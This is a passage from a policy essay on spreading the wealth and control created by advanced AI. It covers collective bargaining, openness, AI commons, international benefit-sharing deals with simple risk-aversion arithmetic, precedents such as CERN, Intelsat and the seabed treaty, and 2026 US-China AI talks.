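*Collective Bargaining in the Information Economy Can Address AI-Driven Power Concentration* (Vincent, Prewitt and Li, 2025) starts from the fact that copying information costs almost nothing, so competition pushes its price towards zero. Suppose 500 local newspapers report on the same drought. An AI company needs only one newspaper's coverage, and each editor would rather accept a small fee than see a rival take it. If all 500 negotiate together, the company has to offer better terms or do without their coverage.

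Vincent and colleagues want journalists, researchers, artists and ordinary users to form groups that can bargain like this over both money and limits on use. They describe information these groups hold as a "third state" between private control and full publication. They argue that publishing everything would mostly help those with the most capital to exploit it, even though it sounds more equal. The property company with a thousand machines, for example, would gain far more from a free public archive than the tenants.

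The legal obstacle is antitrust law, which often forbids competitors from setting terms together, so Vincent and colleagues ask regulators for an explicit exemption. Timing may be a bigger problem. A company that has already copied a newspaper's archive has little reason to pay for it unless a court orders it to, and a company with a superintelligence that could do its own reporting and research would need human sources even less. Bargaining could help people acquire a stake while AI companies still want something from them, especially if people asked for voting shares or computing time instead of a yearly fee. But it would be a poor way to protect that stake once the companies no longer needed them.

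### Bostrom on openness

In *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017), Bostrom asked what would happen if developers published their code and discoveries. He thought openness would make a small group less likely to monopolise the benefits of advanced AI, but would also make the race closer. If everyone had the same algorithms, more teams would stay near the front, and a leader that slowed down to make its system safe could lose its place to a less careful team.

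His example was a safety mechanism that takes six months to build after the rest of the AI is finished. Epoch AI estimates that open models have trailed closed ones by four months on average since January 2026. At that gap, a leader that paused for six months would end up two months behind the open developers if they kept going at the same pace. But *How far behind are open models?* puts the gap at eight to ten months on tests with private questions, which would leave the leader still ahead after the pause. Either way, keeping all weights secret wouldn't restore the option of pausing, because the leading closed companies are also close behind one another.

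Bostrom also expected compute to matter more once algorithms were public. He thought this might spread influence roughly in line with existing wealth and power, because many people and governments could buy computers, whereas one small team might keep a crucial discovery to itself. Compute does matter a great deal, but only a few companies can now afford the largest clusters, so his prediction about influence has held up less well.

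He also warned that openness is not a real commitment to share if the developer can reverse it. OpenAI began with openness as part of its identity, but it now keeps the weights of its most capable models private. Governments can also reverse openness. In July 2026, Amodei (2026) responded in *Our position on open-weights models* to reports that American officials were considering a ban on US companies using Chinese open models. He opposed a ban and called open models without dangerous capabilities a public good that costs nothing "besides the compute needed to run them". For the tenants' association, getting that compute is most of the problem.

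Bostrom favoured some kinds of openness more than others. He considered sharing safety methods almost entirely beneficial, and he supported letting outsiders see a project's goals and governance. A commons could do both without publishing the weights of its most dangerous models.

### Could a commons hold its own?

A commons has some advantages over a public fund. A president can threaten seven commissioners far more easily than millions of members. If many of those members hold copies of the weights, seizing one data centre won't take the model away from them. People who use a system every day are also likely to notice when it gets worse, and they have a reason to complain.

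Free software is the best precedent. Volunteers and companies have maintained the Linux operating system together for more than thirty years, and much of the internet runs on it. LAION, a nonprofit with access to public supercomputers, built an AI model connecting language and sound that people downloaded 14 million times a month in early 2026. Tan and colleagues think this shows that open communities can match companies when somebody provides the computers.

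A Linux contributor needs only an ordinary computer, but the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) puts the cost of developing a leading AI model at hundreds of millions of dollars. A cooperative with ten million members who each paid $100 a year would have $1 billion, which might pay for developing one or two such models but not for running them on a large scale. Anthropic took in $1 billion every five or six days in the third quarter of 2026. The cooperative could still train smaller models, and it could improve models released by companies as long as companies kept releasing them.

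If the cooperative published its weights, anyone could free-ride by using the model without paying the $100. The cooperative could give away the weights and charge for computing time instead, which it can deny to people who don't pay. But a cloud company with cheaper chips might then offer the same model for less and keep the profit. Some licences require those who benefit to contribute something back, but Garrido-Merchán considers it an open question how well anyone could enforce them.

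Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* describes a test from October 2026 in which GLM 5.3, an open model, turned published security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users had received the update. Each attack cost roughly $1,000. Such misuse is a strong argument against open access to dangerous models, but a weaker one against a commons, which can exclude outsiders, as the village of Törbel excludes strangers' cows from its pastures. Members could keep dangerous weights in a shared data centre and use them there without downloading them. But without copies in many hands, a government or a thief could take the model by seizing the data centre.

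Most of Ostrom's cases of common ownership involve long-term neighbours. Her answer for larger groups was to put small groups inside them. In Valencia, seven irrigation canals each have their own association, and the heads of these associations sit together on the water court. In Japan, thousands of villages once each looked after their own part of about 12 million hectares of common land. Training a frontier model is harder to divide this way because huge numbers of chips have to exchange results constantly. Federated learning lets members train one model on separate machines, but slow connections make this difficult for the largest models.

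Netting's explanation of why Törbel shared its pasture is also discouraging. He thought communal ownership suited land that produced little per acre, gave unreliable yields, was hard to improve, had to be used over a large area and needed investment from many people. Only the last condition clearly applies to a modern data centre. It is extremely valuable, works all year and improves with every new generation of chips, so its members would have much more to fight over than villagers who share a mountain meadow.

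A rival company can put all its computer chips on one project tomorrow, while a commons may have to hold a vote first. Members could give an elected manager emergency powers, but the manager might keep them. Even with such a manager, a commons would still need a state willing to protect it. When Christian rulers took Valencia from Muslim ones in 1238, many of the old irrigation customs survived, presumably because the new rulers wanted the farmers to go on growing food. A conqueror with superintelligence and robots might have no use for the members of a commons.

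### How a commons differs from wide shareholding

Ostrom and Edella Schlager divided ownership into five rights: to enter a place, to take things from it, to manage it, to exclude others and to sell any of these rights. An ordinary shareholder can sell their shares but can't enter the company's data centre and use the chips, while a Törbel villager can use the pasture and vote on its rules but can't sell those rights to a stranger. Ostrom found many commons that had lasted a very long time even though their members couldn't sell their rights.

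The difference matters most when someone tries to buy control. For example, the founder of the town's factory could pay households for their votes. In a commons, households cannot sell their votes, because the votes come with membership. Members can also take their benefit directly as computing time or goods, so no manager can withhold it by refusing to declare a dividend.

These protections have drawbacks. A family that needs money quickly can't sell its place in the commons, and a family that moves away may lose its place. People outside the boundary get nothing unless the members let them in, much as people without shares stay behind in *Manna*.

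A commons is distinct from a dividend, a state fund and an open-weight model by the first of the two tests, because its users direct the machines and can enforce their claim. It is much less distinct from wide shareholding with votes. A company that gave each person one voting share, banned the sale of shares and let shareholders use its machines would effectively be a commons. A commons is therefore better understood as a version of wide ownership with enforceable control, designed to stop anyone from buying up that control, than as an eighth outcome.

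Common ownership does less well on the test of realism. Commons of software and data already exist, and a commons for smaller AI models is within reach, but nobody is close to building one that could train and control a superintelligence. Its members would need enough compute of their own to keep the commons useful if companies stopped releasing models, and a steady income to replace aging hardware. They would also need supportive laws and a way to check for themselves that computing time was divided according to agreed rules. All of this would have to be in place while companies and governments still needed something from them.

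The most plausible route is probably for governments to build the data centres and let bodies elected by the users set the rules. A government that paid for the chips could take them back, so those bodies would need legal ownership, which few governments would give up willingly. In a commons covering a whole country, the users would be mostly the same people as the voters, so it would differ from democratic state ownership mainly in letting them vote on how the data centres are run separately from other issues. A commons for all of humanity would require states to agree, as they have tried to do in treaties on the seabed and outer space.

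## Could the benefits be shared between countries?

A law that divided AI wealth equally among US residents would leave out about 96 per cent of humanity. A government can generally tax only companies and people within its reach, and the leading AI companies are American, with the Chinese ones some months behind. American companies also design most of the best chips. TSMC makes them in Taiwan and depends on machines from ASML in the Netherlands. In early 2025 the United States had about three-quarters of the computing power in the AI supercomputers that Epoch AI had counted, China had about 15 per cent, and all other countries together had roughly a tenth.

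A country without an AI company could still benefit from cheap medical advice, and it could tax what its residents buy. But if poor countries can no longer catch up through work, as Trammell and Patel expect, many of those residents will have little to spend.

Voters in rich countries also have a strong reason to keep the money at home. The national fund that Sanders proposes would pay each US resident about $1,020 a year. Split among everyone in the world, the same money would come to $42 each a year. That is two weeks' income for someone living on $3 a day, but people in other countries can't vote in American elections. The windfall clause could send money abroad without a vote, though it relies on a company keeping its promise.

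### A sure fifth or a one-in-five chance

Countries may find it easiest to agree to share the benefits of superintelligence before they know which of them will have the most. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse suggest that the United States and China could each promise now to share them, and to respect the other's sovereignty, if it wins the race to superintelligence. They argue that both should want this, because a guaranteed 20 per cent of power and resources is worth more than a 20 per cent chance of having everything.

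This is true if each extra slice is worth less than the one before. The first fifth might pay for food, medicine and defence, while the last fifth pays for things hardly anyone would miss. A simple way to represent this is to value a share of the world's resources at its square root:

Sure 20 per cent: √0.2 ≈ 0.45

20 per cent chance of everything: 0.2 × √1 + 0.8 × √0 = 0.20

The guarantee is worth more than twice as much as the gamble. By the same rule, a side whose chance of winning is p will accept any guaranteed share above p². A side with a 20 per cent chance would need at least 4 per cent, and one with an 80 per cent chance would need at least 64 per cent. Those minimums add up to 68 per cent, which leaves 32 per cent to bargain over.

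Most people dislike risk more than the square-root rule implies. Economists measure this dislike with an index of relative risk aversion, which is 0.5 for the square root. MacAskill and Moorhouse say it is usually above 1, and US government guidelines use 1.4. At 1.4, if the loser of the race would keep 1 per cent of resources, even a country with an 80 per cent chance of winning would prefer a guaranteed 17 per cent of resources to racing.

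But these numbers describe how people value income, and governments also want power. A country with a fifth of the world's military strength could be at the mercy of one with the other four-fifths, so its fifth might be worth very little. A leader who wants to spread an ideology as widely as possible may not have diminishing returns either, and would then value the guarantee and the gamble equally.

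A deal could still appeal to such a leader if racing is dangerous. Suppose an unrestrained race has a 30 per cent chance of ending in a catastrophe that leaves both sides with nothing. A side with even odds in the race would then get only 35 per cent of the total on average, so it should prefer a guaranteed half even if it doesn't mind risk. MacAskill and Moorhouse similarly argue that a smaller fraction of a much larger total can be the better deal.

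### Why the deal could fail

If only one side is confident of winning, a deal is still possible, but on worse terms for the other. A favourite with a 95 per cent chance of winning would ask for at least 90 per cent of the benefits. If both sides are too confident, there may be no deal that both would accept. When each thinks it has a 75 per cent chance, each wants at least 56 per cent of the benefits, which adds up to 112 per cent. They could compare evidence, but a government that proved how good its secret models were might also show its rival what to copy.

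Even a deal that both sides like may not last. MacAskill and Moorhouse acknowledge that once superintelligence exists, the winner of the race to build it will no longer have an incentive to share. According to Forethought's *AGI and World Government*, the first project to build superintelligence might quickly automate more than 99 per cent of the economy and disarm every other military without bloodshed. The project could give power back, for example by publishing its models, but nobody could force it to.

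Suppose the United States and China have even odds of winning the race, and each promises to split everything equally if it wins. Racing is worth 0.5 to each under the square-root rule, and a deal that both keep is worth 0.71. But the deal requires China to stop some projects, which cuts its chance of winning to 30 per cent. If China intends to keep its own promise, it should sign only if it is at least 58 per cent sure that the United States would keep its promise after winning.

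China might be more confident if the United States gave it something in advance. Each country could give the other shares in its AI companies or put some of its data centres on the other's territory. A superintelligence might find a way around these safeguards, though, and few governments would want a rival guarding their chips. MacAskill and Moorhouse hope that AI will make promises easier to enforce, much as treaty-enforcing chips do in *AI 2027*. But AI good enough to enforce the deal might arrive only when one side no longer needs the deal.

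Each side would also have to check that the other was complying. MacAskill and Moorhouse give the example of biological weapons, which all major countries would probably prefer nobody to develop, but a ban is very hard to verify. The Soviet Union joined such a ban in the 1970s and then secretly ran an enormous weapons programme. Large data centres are easier to find than germ laboratories because they use as much electricity as a city. But an inspector who counted every chip could still miss a discovery that made each one ten times as productive. It would also be hard to tell whether a payment was half of the winner's income if most of its automated firms traded only with one another.

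A deal between the two leaders could still exclude the 6.5 billion people who live in neither country. Under the square-root rule, a country with no chance of winning would accept any share above zero, so the leaders have little reason to offer it more than a tiny share. The Netherlands and Taiwan can use their chip industries as leverage, and the Gulf states can use their money and energy. Bangladesh has much less leverage, and even the Dutch would lose theirs once the leaders could build chipmaking machines themselves.

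### A laboratory, a consortium or a stock market

Proposals for sharing AGI between countries often borrow from existing institutions. The table compares a joint public laboratory like CERN, a shareholding consortium like the satellite operator Intelsat, and a system in which anyone may buy shares in AI companies.

| | Joint laboratory | Consortium | Open investment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who owns it? | Member governments together | Members, in proportion to their shares | Anyone who buys shares |
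| Who votes? | Each country has one vote | Members, mostly in proportion to their shares | Holders of voting shares, within the host country's laws |
| How does a member leave? | It gives notice and stops paying | It withdraws and recovers its investment | It sells its shares |
| What do members receive? | Research results and access | Services and a return on their investment | Dividends and gains in the share price |

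**A joint laboratory.** Twelve European countries founded CERN, the particle physics laboratory near Geneva, in 1954. Richer members pay more, but each country has one vote. The founding treaty bars CERN from military work and requires it to make its results available. In 1993, CERN gave away the software behind the World Wide Web.

The main objection to copying CERN is that no member stood to gain a fortune or a decisive weapon from particle physics, so nobody had much reason to keep the best accelerator for themselves. An AI laboratory would also need far more money. CERN spends roughly $1.5 billion a year, so the $110 billion that OpenAI raised in early 2026 could fund it for about seventy years. Supporters can reply that a joint laboratory doesn't have to build the most advanced AI. It could develop safety methods and run good models for countries that can't afford the chips. That would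 be useful, but the wealth and control would stay with whoever had the most advanced AI.

Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* favors a consortium modeled on Intelsat. It argues that most of the benefit would come from giving the project a monopoly on AGI development and making it harder for the leading country to become a dictatorship.

The monopoly is also the main objection to the project, because anyone who captured it would have no rival left to stop them. The reply is that one country may well get far ahead anyway, and partners with votes and staff inside the project can restrain it better than outsiders could. How much better depends on where the data centres are. If the United States hosted all of them, it could ignore its partners' votes and lock their staff out.

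**Open global investment.** *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (Bostrom, 2025) describes a model in which one or more companies develop AGI. Governments would set rules for responsible development, encourage people around the world to buy shares, and reduce the risk that a state seizes them. The companies would strengthen their governance, and countries could add treaties where possible. Bostrom calls this "basically the status quo", or at least something the status quo partly resembles, and says he isn't strongly convinced of the idea.

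The biggest advantage of open global investment is that investors can buy shares now, while a new international body could take years to negotiate. Bostrom thinks the model compares especially well with projects like CERN, Intelsat or the Manhattan Project if AGI is coming soon. He also considers it robust because it relies on long-tested property rights, according to *Open global investment comparisons and critique*.

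The main objection is that people without savings can't buy shares, but their governments could buy some for them. If a country of 50 million people invested $1 billion, or $20 each, and the shares rose a hundredfold, each person's $20 would become $2,000. A fund that paid out 5 per cent a year would then give each person $100 a year. Rich countries could donate the first $1 billion, which would cost them far less than sharing the profits later.

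Foreign shareholders would still depend on how the host country treats them. Sanders's bill would halve their stakes in American AI companies and use the new public shares to benefit people in the United States. A host country that needs foreign capital has a good reason to treat investors fairly, but a company whose robots can build its next data centre may no longer need their money.

### The common heritage of mankind

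Countries have tried before to share a resource that only a few of them could reach. In 1967 Arvid Pardo, Malta's ambassador to the United Nations, proposed making the deep seabed and its minerals the "common heritage of mankind". The 1982 UN Convention on the Law of the Sea adopted the idea and created an International Seabed Authority to license mining and share the proceeds. The authority would also have its own mining company, the Enterprise. Each private applicant had to identify two sites of similar value, and the authority would reserve one for the Enterprise or for developing countries. Miners also had to be willing to sell the Enterprise their technology.

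President Reagan refused to sign, and so did Britain and West Germany. By then everybody had a fair idea of which countries would be able to mine, so uncertainty about who would benefit could no longer help them agree. In 1994 negotiators dropped the compulsory technology sales and the limits on production, and most rich countries then joined, though the United States never did.

By early 2025 the authority had issued about thirty exploration contracts, but neither the Enterprise nor anyone else had begun commercial mining, so there was no mining revenue to share. Some of the sites reserved for developing countries had gone to subsidiaries of a Canadian firm, The Metals Company, with Nauru and Tonga as their sponsors. In April 2025, as interest in battery metals grew, President Trump ordered officials to speed up seabed permits under American law. The Metals Company applied for one within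 days, without waiting for the authority's approval.

The Moon Agreement of 1979 used the same phrase for the Moon's resources. Its members promised that when mining was about to become feasible, they would write rules for sharing the benefits. This postponed the hardest negotiation until countries would know which of them were likely to gain the most. The United States, Russia and China never joined. Saudi Arabia joined but left in January 2024, after signing the American-led Artemis Accords, which accept space mining. American law has let citizens own what they extract in space since 2015.

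The earlier Outer Space Treaty did better. The United States and the Soviet Union signed it in January 1967, two and a half years before the first Moon landing, when either might still have got there first. It bans countries from claiming the Moon as territory, and MacAskill and Moorhouse point out that it has lasted nearly 60 years with hardly any change. This is good evidence for agreeing early, though each country gave up only a claim it could not yet use, and neither promised the other any income.

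### What happened to Intelsat

Intelsat is a more encouraging precedent because it shared a resource that was already useful. The United States led the world in communications satellites when it founded the consortium with mostly rich countries in 1964. Comsat, an American company created by Congress, held 61 per cent of the shares at first and managed the satellites. From 1973, each member's share depended on how much it used the system, and no member could cast more than 40 per cent of the board's votes. The American share fell to about a quarter in the 1980s, and more than 140 countries eventually joined. Users paid the same price for the same service everywhere, which kept calls to poor countries affordable.

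The United States shared Intelsat partly because it needed the other countries. A satellite call from New York to Lagos requires a ground station in Nigeria and the Nigerian government's permission to use it. An automated economy might not need foreign partners. The Soviet Union also stayed out of Intelsat and set up its own network.

In 1984, Reagan decided to let private American satellites compete with Intelsat, and undersea fibre-optic cables took much of its telephone traffic. The members turned Intelsat into a private company in 2001 and received shares in it. Private-equity investors bought the company in 2005, it went bankrupt in 2020, and the Luxembourg operator SES bought it in 2025. A small intergovernmental body remained to protect services for countries that depended on the satellites.

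The members got more than three decades of shared service and ended with a stake they could sell, which is much more than the seabed treaty has delivered. But they kept control only until private competitors made the old arrangement hard to sustain, which helps explain why the Forethought proposal requires a monopoly. An AI consortium with faster private rivals might have to change in the same way, and much sooner.

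### What the United States and China have agreed

China and the United States held their first dialogue on AI in September 2026 as part of their trade negotiations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Xi Jinping then made a state visit to Washington. The official list of results, in Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026), includes a regular dialogue to "exchange views on risks and benefits related to AI" and a communication channel for AI incidents. Stan's *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (2026) notes that the White House made a similar announcement but didn't define "incident". The summit produced no major breakthroughs, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026).

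Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) reports that Xi called for cooperation on safety risks and for AI to remain under human control. The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the leaders had also agreed that no major military operation should begin without human involvement. Xinhua's account doesn't mention this, and Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026) points out that neither government has explained how it would work.

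None of these agreements commits either country to share AI's income, ownership or control. The word "benefits" appears only as a subject for discussion. Michael Kratsios, the White House science and technology adviser, welcomed the dialogue but rejected any "globalist scheme of control", which seems to rule out the joint laboratory and probably the consortium. Open investment would fit his position better because it could begin without a new international authority.

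Roytburg (2026) reports in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* that China is courting other countries with open-source AI. This gives those countries models they can use, but they still need chips to run them.

The United States is also trying to stay ahead. In the week of the Shenzhen meeting, it tightened restrictions on China's access to advanced chips, including chips Chinese companies rent in data centres abroad. In AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), Bessent argues that American companies must keep their lead and says China's chip industry is "probably many years behind".

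If American officials put their chance of winning at 90 per cent and Chinese officials put theirs at 40 per cent, then under the square-root rule the Americans would want at least 81 per cent of the benefits and the Chinese at least 16 per cent, leaving 3 per cent to bargain over. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami, but the US government has already asked the G20 not to govern AI.
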